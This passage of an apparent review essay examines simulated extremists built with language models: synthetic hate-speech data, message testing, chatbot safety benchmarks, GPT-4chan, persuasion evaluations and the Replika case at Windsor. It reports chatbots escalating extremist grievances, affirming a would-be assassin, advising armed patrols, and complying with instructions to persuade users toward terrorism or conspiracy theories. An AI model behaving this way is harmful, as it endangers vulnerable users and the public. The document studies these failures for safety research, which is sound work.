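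The synthetic posts need to cover the ways members actually express hatred, include harmless posts that look similar, and be labeled correctly. They do not need to contain the same share of hateful posts as a real forum. Developers often train classifiers on a much higher share than they would find in practice, then adjust how readily the classifier flags a post.

Coded language is a weak point, because a model that misreads some of a forum's slang, as the one de Kock and colleagues tested did, is unlikely to use that slang correctly in a training example.

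The loss may not show up in the developer's own tests. Suppose a forum has 1,000 hateful posts, 700 openly hateful and 300 coded. A classifier trained on synthetic posts catches 90% of the open ones and 20% of the coded ones, or 690 in total (69%). But the developer tests it on more synthetic posts, 95% of which are openly hateful because the model rarely writes coded ones. On this test, the classifier catches about 87%. The developer won't see the 18-point gap until somebody tests the classifier on real posts and counts the coded ones separately.

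Safety training can also lead to mislabeled data. If a developer asks for 10,000 hateful posts and the model turns 2,000 of them into ordinary complaints, those 2,000 will still be labeled "hateful", and a classifier trained on them will learn to flag people for complaining. Human reviewers can remove such posts, but this brings back some of the cost that synthetic data was supposed to avoid.

A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction. Pagan and colleagues showed that a program can often tell generated replies from real ones. If all the hateful examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, the classifier may learn to recognise a language model's style. It would then score very well in testing but miss most hatred written by people. Using real and synthetic posts for both labels reduces this risk.

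Buitrago López and colleagues found that their models wrote too little hate speech before training on real reactions, and that one of them wrote too much afterwards. This suggests that developers should check examples from either kind of model before using them. But the study aimed for realistic simulation, and a classifier might still benefit from unrealistic examples. To find out, a developer could train copies of the same classifier on real posts, on synthetic posts and on a mixture, then test them all on real posts from a later month. The mixture could well do best, because real posts would contain current slang and synthetic ones could cover targets that rarely appear in real posts.

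Even a good result would solve only part of the problem. According to Blasiak, automated moderation of text has improved, but it performs much worse on images, memes and video. Most programs also classify posts rather than people, and attempts to identify individuals at risk produce many false positives. Synthetic posts can be used to train a classifier to recognize hateful sentences, but not to predict which of the people who write such sentences will go on to hurt someone, because no real person wrote the synthetic posts.

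### Trying out messages and rules

People who run campaigns against extremism want to know whether a message works before real people see it, because a bad one can do lasting harm. Practitioners in Blasiak's workshops feared that a single misreading or badly timed message could permanently put someone off seeking help. Testing on simulated members of extremist communities harms nobody, costs little, and lets campaigners compare fifty versions of a message instead of two.

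For this use, the simulated members have to change their minds when real ones would, and by about as much. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) first compared simulated political personas with data from real people. The personas had roughly the right partisan opinions but varied too little within each group and showed stereotypical biases. The researchers then gave agents different personalities, based on the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, and ran 1,080 structured dialogues to see which rhetorical strategies persuaded whom. The agents changed their beliefs more than people do.

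These were political personas, not members of extremist communities. An extremist's beliefs may be harder to shift than an ordinary partisan's, which would make the same simulation less accurate.

A simulation that both exaggerates shifts in opinion and understates differences between people is especially misleading for anyone planning a campaign. Suppose a message lowers real members' support for violence by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. The simulation shows a shift of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Researchers often measure an effect as the shift divided by the standard deviation, so the simulated effect is 0.8, four times the real effect of 0.2.

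The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8, a trial needs about 25 people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, it needs about 390. A campaign that relied on the simulation and recruited 25 people per group would detect the real effect about one time in ten. It would probably abandon a message that works, without knowing that the simulation had overstated the effect.

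The cost estimate would be wrong too. If the simulation predicts that a €20,000 campaign will lead 1,000 people to drop their support for violence, the campaign appears to cost €20 per person. If the real number is 250, it costs €80 per person, and the money might have done more good as a youth worker's salary.

The simulation could still identify the best message if it exaggerated the effect of every message equally, because their order would stay the same. The dialogues that Al Ali and colleagues ran are weak evidence that it can, since they reproduced the interaction patterns that theory predicts. The model has probably learned about theories of persuasion from its training data, and could reproduce their predictions whether or not they hold for a particular group. The exaggeration may also be uneven. Suppose a factual rebuttal moves simulated members by 0.8 points and real ones by 0.1,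 while a former member's story moves simulated members by 0.6 and real ones by 0.2. The campaign would choose the rebuttal and get half the effect it could have had.

Averages can also hide people whose views a message hardens. Imagine that among 100 real members, 30 soften by a point, 15 harden by a point and the rest do not change. The average improves by 0.15. If simulated members agree too readily, the simulation may show only softening, and the campaign will not learn about the 15 until after the message has hardened their views.

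*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, which examines whether models will argue for dangerous causes, rejects simulated audiences outright as unrealistic and unable to model beliefs reliably. This objection is reasonable when the goal is to estimate how many people a message would persuade, but too broad if it is meant to cover every use.

A simulation of extremists alone would leave out how bystanders react to hateful posts and the replies to them. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) tested this with real people, using a chatbot built for the study. The chatbot, Civilbot, replies to hateful posts with counter-speech, which challenges the hatred or offers an alternative to it. The researchers varied the sentence type, tone and aim of the replies to produce eight strategies. The participants were bystanders from online communities who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each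 chose eight topics, read a hateful post and a reply on each one, and answered questions about their attitudes before and after.

The bot's replies had subtle and sometimes opposing effects on what bystanders would do. They encouraged some people to speak up and showed them how. In other cases, they replaced a reply the person might have written, or discouraged people from joining in because the bot had performed badly. Some people wanted to step in because the bot's limitations frustrated them. A model asked to play a bystander might well produce the first reaction, but a campaign would be unlikely to trust it to estimate how common each one is.

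Researchers also lack the ground truth they would need to correct a simulation of lasting change. Blasiak points out that evidence for the long-term effects of online interventions is weak even among real people, because campaigns mostly count clicks and other short-term responses.

Testing moderation rules raises the same difficulties. One example is the simulated warning label that increased the spread of hateful posts on Bluesky. In both cases, the safest results are the ones a person can check by reading. If a simulated member misunderstands a message or finds a loophole in a rule, the campaign or the moderator can read the wording to see whether the problem is real. A simulation that finds such problems is useful even if it misses more than it finds and gets every percentage wrong.

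### Simulated users who test chatbots

People drifting towards extremism talk to chatbots, so developers need to know how their products respond. Waiting for real cases is unacceptable, so testers play someone at risk or have a language model do it.

The Elevate benchmark does this for radicalisation to violence. It comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which supports an agreement that governments and technology companies made after the livestreamed murder of 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, who works on the benchmark, about its test of 11 chatbots. Rice said that previous safety work had concentrated on practical help, such as planning an attack or producing propaganda. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when somebody's motivation to cause harm is still developing.

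In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain how the benchmark works. The team uses open-source research to write scenarios, which are messages that a vulnerable user might send to a chatbot. A panel of experts, including practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism, reviews the scenarios. A simulated user then starts from each scenario and holds a conversation of several turns with the chatbot, because safeguards can break down over a long conversation. AI and human judges score the chatbot's replies, and the team compares their scores, treating the experts' scores as the standard.

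The two main types of scenario are "exploration" and "expression". In exploration scenarios, the user is looking for information, and the test is whether the chatbot detects a risk that should make it refuse or hold back part of an answer. In expression scenarios, the user has a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid making it more ideological. The criteria came out of workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the most basic is that a chatbot should not escalate the user's ideology.

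A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges fail it. Rice defended this rule to Jankowicz by saying that people disagree about where to draw the line when a user is far from planning an attack. The rule is sensible, but the resulting score doesn't show how much the judges disagreed. With five judges, a chatbot that fails every scenario by three votes to two gets the same score as one that fails them all unanimously, even though many reasonable people would have passed the first chatbot.

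The expert panel is a real strength of the simulation, since its members know how people at risk talk. But they talk to such people face to face or in counselling, and someone alone with a chatbot may write quite differently. Windeler and Rice do not report comparing the simulated users' messages with conversations that real people at risk have had with chatbots. Such records are hard to obtain because companies hold them and they are extremely private. Those that become public tend to come from cases that ended in violence, so they are a poor guide to the many people who only vent.

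Simulated extremists can be useful for testing chatbots even if they don't write exactly as real users would. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested general chatbots and companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. As Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* recounts, Arya, a chatbot made by the social network Gab, responded to fears about crime by migrants with the advice to "Arm your household now" and to set up a patrol of trusted white men. Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually conceded over ten exchanges about feminism's supposed harm to men, until it said it would no longer defend feminism. Arya's advice is dangerous whether or not a real user would have typed exactly the same messages, because a single bad reply to a plausible message is enough to show that the fault exists.

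Human testers can find such faults too. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports on an investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan violence. These researchers were also simulating users, and nobody seems to find the result less alarming because of that.

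Chatbots' failure rates and rankings depend on the benchmark's mix of scenarios. Suppose chatbot X fails 4% of requests for information and 36% of grievances, while chatbot Y fails 14% of each. If the scenarios are split evenly between the two types, X fails 20% overall and ranks below Y. If 90% are requests, X fails about 7% overall and ranks above Y.

| Chatbot | Failure rate on the benchmark (50% grievances) | Failure rate in use (5% grievances) |
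|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 5.6% |
| Y | 14% | 14% |

Y looks safer on the benchmark, but X would fail less often if only 5% of real risky conversations were about grievances. If failures in grievance conversations do more harm, Y might still be the better product. The severity of that harm can justify a benchmark's mix of conversations, but the benchmark's failure rate cannot then be presented as the rate that users experience.

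The simulated user's behaviour after the opening message also affects the result. If simulated people are as easy to persuade as those in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, one kind reply from the chatbot may calm the user down, and the conversation will never reach the point at which safeguards break. A simulated user instructed to keep pushing may instead find failures that few real people would provoke. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating simulated users in conversations of several turns, which includes labelling the kinds of feedback in users' messages. Comparing simulated users with real ones in this way could at least show whether they object, rephrase or give up as often.

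Mental health tests have gone furthest in having outside experts check the results. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five kinds of vulnerability, six intentions and nine chatbots, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Twenty-seven doctors then rated a sample of 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied, what vulnerability the user was supposed to have or how the automated judge had scored the exchange.

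This is a careful check on the automated judge but a weaker one on the simulated users, because each doctor saw only one message and one reply, and a series of realistic messages can still form an unrealistic conversation. One of the researchers did assess whole conversations, but for concerning behaviour rather than realism.

The chatbot in the test can be unrealistic too. Most testers connect to a model through an API, which is meant for other programs, while the public uses an app or a website that may behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two channels in 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 about delusional and conspiratorial ideas, each 20 turns long. If the conversations were evenly divided, each combination of model and channel had 14, and a failure rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 26 points. A test of this size can therefore detect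 only large differences.

### Plausible partners and accurate forecasts

A simulated training partner may only need to be plausible, but a forecast must be accurate. Flight simulators are more useful because they let pilots practise engine failures far more often than they will ever meet them. Similarly, a course for social workers can have half of its simulated clients reveal a plan for an attack, even if only one real client in a thousand has such a plan, but a forecast that overstated the rate that much would be worthless.

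Former members and experienced practitioners should judge whether a simulation is plausible, because outsiders may find a stereotype more convincing than the truth. When trainees are learning how to get a response, the objection in *Roleplay-doh* also applies, because the simulated partner must react to good and bad technique as a real person would. The simulated child in Virtual Kids, for example, can have an invented name, family and hobby, but the training would do harm if pressure led the child to give true answers instead of false ones.

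Unrealistic proportions of dangerous clients can also do harm if nobody mentions them. Suppose a trainee learns to recognise 90% of the clients who are planning an attack and wrongly suspects 10% of the others. In a course where half of the clients have a plan, 90% of the trainee's suspicions are right. If one of 1,000 real clients has a plan, the trainee will suspect about 100 innocent people, and fewer than 1% of the suspicions will be right. The course needs to teach how rare the danger is, because the simulation makes it look common.

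Problems are likely when people reuse a simulation for a different purpose. A police force might buy a persona for practising conversations and later ask it to predict what a real group will do next, or [use such a persona on real suspects]. Its answers would sound as convincing as they did in the classroom, but nobody would have tested it for the new use. An expert's finding that the persona is believable doesn't show whether its predictions come true.

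## Can simulated extremists radicalise real people?

People who talk to a simulated extremist in a classroom or laboratory know that it is a simulation. Outside those settings, the same technology could reach people who don't know this, and it might radicalise some of them by gradually drawing them towards extremist beliefs and, in a few cases, violence.

Language models could radicalise people in three ways, which public debate often mixes up. Someone may release or leak a simulation of an extremist community. Someone may instruct an ordinary chatbot to argue for an extreme view without imitating any group. Or a companion chatbot may agree with a user who already holds an extreme view. The remedies differ. Nobody can recall a simulation once thousands of people have downloaded it. A chatbot can refuse an instruction to argue for terrorism, but a lonely user who wants reassurance may never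 ask for anything that triggers a refusal.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known released simulation imitated /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racism, antisemitism and misogyny are routine. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, announced that he had built it and set it to post on the board. The Next Web, citing his video, reports that he fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on more than 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/. Kilcher was pleased with the likeness and said the model captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism and distrust of all information.

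He then connected the model to a program that posted automatically under the flag of the Seychelles. Users soon noticed that one poster with that flag was replying everywhere. According to Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, some suspected a bot and others blamed undercover government officials, whom the board's users constantly expect. The biggest clue was the many blank replies. Real users also post without text, but they usually attach an image, which the model could not do.

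Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. Most users had not noticed nine other bots that had been running for the previous 24 hours. Together the bots had written over 15,000 replies in a day, more than 10% of the board's posts that day. He adjusted them and ran them for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

Users identified the Seychelles bot by its flag, posting speed and blank replies rather than its opinions. This is only weak evidence that the bot imitated /pol/ faithfully, because incoherent abuse from strangers is normal there. Kilcher had first planned a paper treating the exercise as a kind of Turing test, but The Gradient (2022) reports that he dropped the idea.

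No one measured whether the posts changed what readers believed. Kilcher argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language, and he was probably right about regular users. The board gets around 150,000 posts a day, so the bots' 30,000 posts equalled about a fifth of one day's traffic and resembled what was already there. The argument would not hold elsewhere. On a hobby forum with 500 posts a day, the same number would equal two months of posts, and the readers would not have gone looking for hatred.

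Most of the dispute was about the release. Kilcher had put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and part of the argument took place on the model's page. The user KCramer opened a thread there called *Decision to Post*, accepting that someone might train and test such a model but objecting to letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved exposing teenagers to generated hatred without their knowledge, and that researchers should have to register and describe their project before downloading the model.

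Kilcher asked her for one concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-J or a list of swear words. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". The company had still kept the model online because it thought researchers could learn from it, though with warnings and without the box that let visitors try it.

Nobody in the dispute gave Kilcher the example of concrete harm he asked for. But The Gradient pointed out that the lack of a documented victim within days of a release proves very little, and a finished model saves a harasser the work of training one. Kilcher replied that he had kept the posting program to himself and that most sites require a login, which would stop his method. Those barriers made automated posting harder, but they didn't prevent people from copying and pasting the model's output.

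The claimed scientific benefit was also smaller than it looked. Kilcher reported that the model beat GPT-3 and GPT-J on a test of truthfulness. On the test's multiple-choice part, which is full of popular misconceptions, all three models did worse than random guessing. Training GPT-J on random text would therefore also have raised its score.

Hugging Face restricted access to the model and soon removed it, after more than 1,400 downloads. Several people had already shared copies elsewhere.

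### The warning from 2020

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), two terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, tested GPT-3 soon after OpenAI gave researchers access to it. Their centre had needed 10 to 12 hours of training on manifestos to make its predecessor, GPT-2, write like a white supremacist killer, and the result could write only in the style of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed just a few examples in its prompt. It answered questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory neutrally at first, but answered as a believer once the prompt contained a few believers' answers. It could also continue a neo-Nazi forum thread in several voices.

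McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong. They mainly feared an unregulated copy, which they expected extremists to turn into an efficient recruiting tool. Their study is good evidence that a model could produce the material cheaply, but it doesn't show how well the material works, because they did not test GPT-3's text on potential recruits. They judged the text against features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement, and recommended a survey to find out whether readers would believe it.

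The unregulated copies arrived quickly. GPT-4chan appeared less than two years later, and anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-3. Extremist personas have also turned up on ordinary entertainment platforms. On Character.AI, a persona that its creator described as a senior Islamic State commander tried to recruit Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government. In his official report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) named chatbot radicalisation as the most difficult problem that generative AI raises for terrorism law.

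As far as anyone can tell, no one has yet built an efficient recruiting tool. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism*, thinks somebody made the commander persona as satire or provocation, and finds little evidence that terrorists have built chatbots to win recruits. This is compatible with the headline claim in the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, taken from Hall, that "terrorist chatbots already exist", because Hall was describing personas that people present as fun. Such a persona could still influence someone, but that person would have to find it and keep talking to it.

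### Persuasion on request

A chatbot can argue for extremism without imitating an extremist. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE), which measures how often a model tries to persuade a user, regardless of whether it would succeed. The model receives an instruction to persuade the user of a statement, along with a message in which the user disagrees. The statements range from harmless matters of taste, through conspiracy theories, to terrorism and other serious crimes.

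The test found a gap in safety training. Leading models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when told to persuade someone else to commit one. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried to persuade on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The table gives the approximate share of clearly harmful topics on which each model tried to persuade.

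| Model | Attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, older) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), low reasoning | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), high reasoning | 25% |

The "reasoning" setting, which controls how much a model works through a request before answering, made no difference to the GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time after Kowal and colleagues removed the claim that this was a research study and a line urging the model to try its hardest, so forceful wording alone does not explain its high rate.

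The near-zero rates show that developers can train this behaviour out of a model, but they apply only to the worst topics. On conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused just 15% to 20% of the time and argued the case the rest of the time. In a small student replication, Begmuratov (2026) found that four open-weight models tried to promote conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. Models will therefore refuse requests to argue for a fringe belief far less often than requests to argue for an attack.

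All three companies have since released newer models, but there appear to be no comparable published results for them. The old results are a poor guide to the newer models, since the rate for Google's Pro models rose and fell sharply from one release to the next.

A model's willingness to try to persuade people also doesn't show that it would succeed. Kowal and colleagues say that nobody can ethically test whether a model talks people into terrorism. They point instead to studies in which models changed people's views on conspiracy theories, vaccination, voting and climate change. Those studies make it plausible that a model could win some agreement with an extremist claim. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone would join a violent group, which demands far more of a person than changing an answer on a questionnaire.

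Google's own manipulation tests address the question more directly. Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models, but Google saw no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues disagree with that reading because the odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5. They think the new model probably is more persuasive and that the test had too few participants to prove it. That is a reasonable best guess, but some error bars covered almost the whole chart, so the results are also compatible with no change.

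### Agents that look for recruits

A persuasive model is of little use to a recruiter until it reaches people. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* describes how AI agents, which can plan and use online tools by themselves, might identify vulnerable people, contact them through an invented persona, and keep up a personal conversation with each of them. Human recruiters already work this way, but each can manage only a few relationships at a time.

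This remains a hypothesis. RSIS knows of no organised use of chatbots for radicalisation, let alone of agents that find their own targets. It considers first contact with a stranger the missing step, because an agent would need to open and run social media accounts without the platform noticing.

An experiment on Reddit suggests that this obstacle is not very high. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that researchers from Zurich used undisclosed accounts to post AI-generated text to real users. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said the topic's importance justified breaking the forum's rules, while critics called it a serious violation of research ethics. The personas were not extremists, and humans ran the project, but it shows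 that invented members of a group can talk to strangers who believe they are real.

### Companions that agree

A companion chatbot may encourage an extremist without simulating one. For its July 2026 report, ISD measured how often ten chatbots, three of them companions, gave risky replies to scripted messages, with researchers rating about 1,800 replies. The messages represented three stages: encountering an extremist idea, becoming more convinced of it, and moving towards harmful action.

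Gab's chatbot Arya gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for the nine mainstream systems. If each of those systems also gave 180 replies, Arya alone produced about three-quarters of the ten systems' high-risk replies. Arya is not a companion, and ISD classes it with fringe chatbots designed to promote extremist ideologies. The most alarming figure in the report therefore reflects a company's choice of what its product should argue, not excessive agreeableness.

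The evidence on agreeableness is milder. The companion chatbots were riskier than the mainstream general ones because they more often offered uncritical or emotional support. Across the mainstream systems, the average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher-risk replies more often confirmed a conspiracy theory than called for violence. Safeguards did not get noticeably stronger as the scenarios moved closer to harmful action, and only Claude consistently calmed conversations down.

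No real users took part, so these measurements cover only what chatbots write, not how it affects the people who read it. ISD acknowledges that little data connects such conversations to real-world action. Almost everyone cites the same case as evidence of that connection.

### The man at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion called Sarai on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. A court later sentenced him to nine years.

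The evidence before the court suggests that Chail planned the killing before he began using the chatbot, whereas ISD presents the case as a model example of continual affirmation turning a private fantasy into a belief that the killing would be moral. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records that Chail told a psychiatrist he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. He tried to join the armed forces that spring, partly to get closer to his target. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so Sarai cannot have given him the plan.

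The chatbot, Sarai, may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. Over the 23 days he used the app before his arrest, their chat averaged more than 200 messages a day. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. Three days before the attack, it reassured him that acting earlier than planned would be all right. He expected to die and be united with Sarai, and told a psychiatrist that this was quite a big motive.

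Other replies discouraged Chail. On 11 December Sarai wrote that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that remembering these words had made him give himself up. He had reasons to present himself favourably, and according to the court, the officer saw him first and had drawn a taser before Chail dropped the crossbow. But it would be inconsistent to accept his account of the chatbot's encouragement without at least considering this claim too.

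Chail was also seriously ill. He reported hearing voices and seeing angelic figures, whom he said he had known since primary school, and he believed Sarai was one of them. A psychiatrist who treated him diagnosed a first episode of psychosis, along with depression and signs of autism, and thought his loneliness and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. This is one expert's opinion, and the psychiatric evidence at the hearing conflicted. The safest conclusion is that a chatbot reinforced an existing plan in a very ill man. It is impossible to know whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

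### How many cases are there?

In December 2025 Allen described Chail's case as the only confirmed one in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone towards political violence, with a similar case before the French courts. RSIS also discusses two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024. They had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots, but RSIS concludes that chatbots were not the main source of radicalisation for them or for Chail.

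Much larger numbers usually refer to something other than conversion. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from October 2026, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It examines how the suspects used AI in their operations. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a plot usually has the beliefs already, so these plots are evidence of misuse.

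A handful of doubtful cases among hundreds of millions of users suggests the effect is rare. The count is probably too low, because the conversations are private and mostly become known after an arrest. It could also be too high, since a suspect who talked to a chatbot every day will have talked to it about his beliefs, whether or not it influenced them.

The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) describes a theoretical model that fits this modest reading. The model has four phases: exposure to extreme ideas, reinforcement, attachment to a group and, rarely, violence. The model's developers expect AI to speed up this process in people who are already isolated, aggrieved or unsure of who they are, rather than start it from nothing. A companion like Sarai would act mainly in the reinforcement phase, and a simulated forum in the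 group phase, where bots can stand in for friends. The model organises existing research and does not include new measurements of radicalisation.

### Why a poor imitation can still persuade

The errors that make simulated extremists unreliable don't necessarily make them harmless, because a potential recruit has usually never met a real member and so has nothing to compare the simulation with. A newcomer would miss the misused slang that would give a bot away to veterans of a forum. Raters have found a fine-tuned model's political comments about as believable as real ones, and a newcomer can judge only whether a comment is believable.

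Some errors in a simulation may make it more likely to radicalise people. Suppose 60% of a real forum's posts support its cause, while the rest object, quarrel or discuss football. In a flattened simulation, 95% support it. This would mislead a moderator about the forum, but it would show a newcomer a large and united movement, which is one of the impressions that McGuffie and Newhouse connect with radicalisation. Safety training could have a similar effect by making a simulated extremist unrealistically polite. Real members may insult a newcomer who asks a naive question, whereas the model would answer patiently. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility on people.

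Sarai is the extreme case, because it imitated no extremist community at all. Its influence, whatever it amounted to, came from responding to Chail.

A simulation that is less persuasive than a human recruiter can still win over more people by holding far more conversations. For example, a human who wins over one person in 100 and has time for 50 conversations a year would gain one recruit every two years. A program that wins over only one person in 10,000 would gain ten recruits from 100,000 conversations. However, each conversation also gives a stranger a chance to report the account, and Allen doubts that recruiting chatbots could survive removal by platforms and the authorities for long.

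## What goes wrong when people trust an inaccurate simulation?

Most moderators, police analysts and campaign planners have never talked at length with anyone from the communities they deal with, so, like potential recruits, they have no real member to compare a simulated extremist with. If they trust an inaccurate simulation, they may ban or investigate harmless people and miss the ones they were looking for.

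### Why a wrong simulation can look right

Readers tend to mistake coherence for authenticity. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), participants rated public figures' real debate answers and a model's imitations of them. When participants saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations 0.66 standard deviations higher for authenticity and 1.25 higher for coherence. The authenticity gap shrank to 0.22 when they compared the two directly. People speaking live ramble and dodge questions, so the model's polish probably explains part of the result. These participants could at least draw on what they knew about the public figures, whereas few moderators know how a typical incel talks.

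Reading more of a simulation may not help people recognise it as one. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that people often mistook simulated Reddit discussions for real ones, and that the length of a discussion made no significant difference. In *Point of Order* (2025), crowd-workers who read four consecutive remarks from simulated civic meetings recognised them as simulated only 44.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Neither study used a fringe group, and both tested only whether the text seemed human, a test that a caricature can also pass.

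People who know the person being simulated are harder to fool. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some simulated replies more often than the person's own, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Twelve judges are too few to settle much, but *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) is consistent with this. Participants agreed that a simulated person with Down syndrome gave accurate information about interests and daily routines, but many found its speech too polished and scripted to be realistic, a problem that checking only the facts would have missed.

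Even experts in a group's writing can mistake a simulation for the real thing. Baele (2024), in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, asked academics who had published research on extremist language to decide which texts came from a group. One survey used paragraphs in the style of Islamic State (ISIS) magazines and the other used incel forum posts. According to a guide to the study by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, when experts did not know that a model had written some of the texts, they attributed 87% of the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS, one percentage point more than for the genuine ones. Experts who did know were only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

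The model, which dates from 2022 or earlier, produced a lot of obvious junk, and most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's language corrected small mistakes. The experts also judged short texts individually. An expert can tell from one paragraph whether a group might have written it, but not how often the group writes such things, so the experts could have missed exaggeration.

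It is less certain that a simulation gains trust by matching a reader's stereotype. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each persona. Some took stereotypes as a sign of AI, and wrongly attributed some human-written personas to AI. Readers may expect less individuality from extremists than from ordinary people, and so be less suspicious of a stereotypical extremist, but nobody seems to have tested this.

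Asking real members would not always show whether a simulation is accurate. VOX-Pol's *Between Suspicion and Selection* describes incel and white supremacist forums whose users constantly worry about infiltrators. Users of the incel forum are fiercely hostile to newcomers, which drives away some genuine incels too. If they rejected a simulated persona, that would not prove it was unrealistic.

### A detector built from simulated posts

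Suppose a platform trains a detector on simulated extremist posts, and it catches 95% of extremists and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a test with equal numbers of extremists and non-extremists, 95% of the people it flags are extremists, which seems good enough to act on.

The platform then runs the detector on 100,000 users, of whom 100 are extremists. It flags 95 of the extremists and 4,995 (5%) of the other 99,900 users, so only 1.9% of the 5,090 flagged users are extremists. As with the trainee social worker's suspicions, the cause is the low base rate, meaning the share of extremists among the people examined. It was 50% in the test but is only 0.1% here. For half of the flagged users to be extremists, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 non-extremists.

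That calculation assumes that the simulated posts resembled real ones. Suppose instead that they exaggerated extremists' anger, so the detector learned to associate extremism with rage. Of the 100 real extremists, 40 write angrily and 60 write mildly, perhaps because they are trying to win people over. Another 5,000 users aren't extremists but are angry about football, their employer or the government. The detector catches 95% of the angry extremists (38) and 20% of the mild ones (12). It also flags 60% of the angry non-extremists (3,000) and 5% of the remaining 94,900 users (4,745).

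| | Accurate training posts | Exaggerated training posts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremists flagged | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Others flagged | 4,995 of 99,900 | 7,745 of 99,900 |
| Share of flagged users who are extremists | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Because of the exaggeration, the detector misses half of the extremists and flags 2,750 more innocent people. As with coded language, a test on simulated posts would not reveal the problem.

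A platform could reasonably use even the worse detector to decide whose posts a trained person should read first. A user it flags is about six times as likely to be an extremist as a user chosen at random, and a user flagged by the better detector is 19 times as likely. But spending 20 minutes on each of the 5,090 accounts flagged by the better detector would take about 1,700 hours, so the platform will be tempted to skip the reading and act on the flags alone.

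Human review also helps less if the reviewers share the detector's mistakes. Reviewers who are as accurate as the better detector but make unrelated errors would confirm about 90 extremists and 250 innocent people, so about a quarter of the people they confirmed would be extremists. Reviewers who learned what an extremist sounds like from the same simulation would confirm many more innocent people, because they would mistake the same angry posts for extremist ones as the detector did.

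### Overwatch

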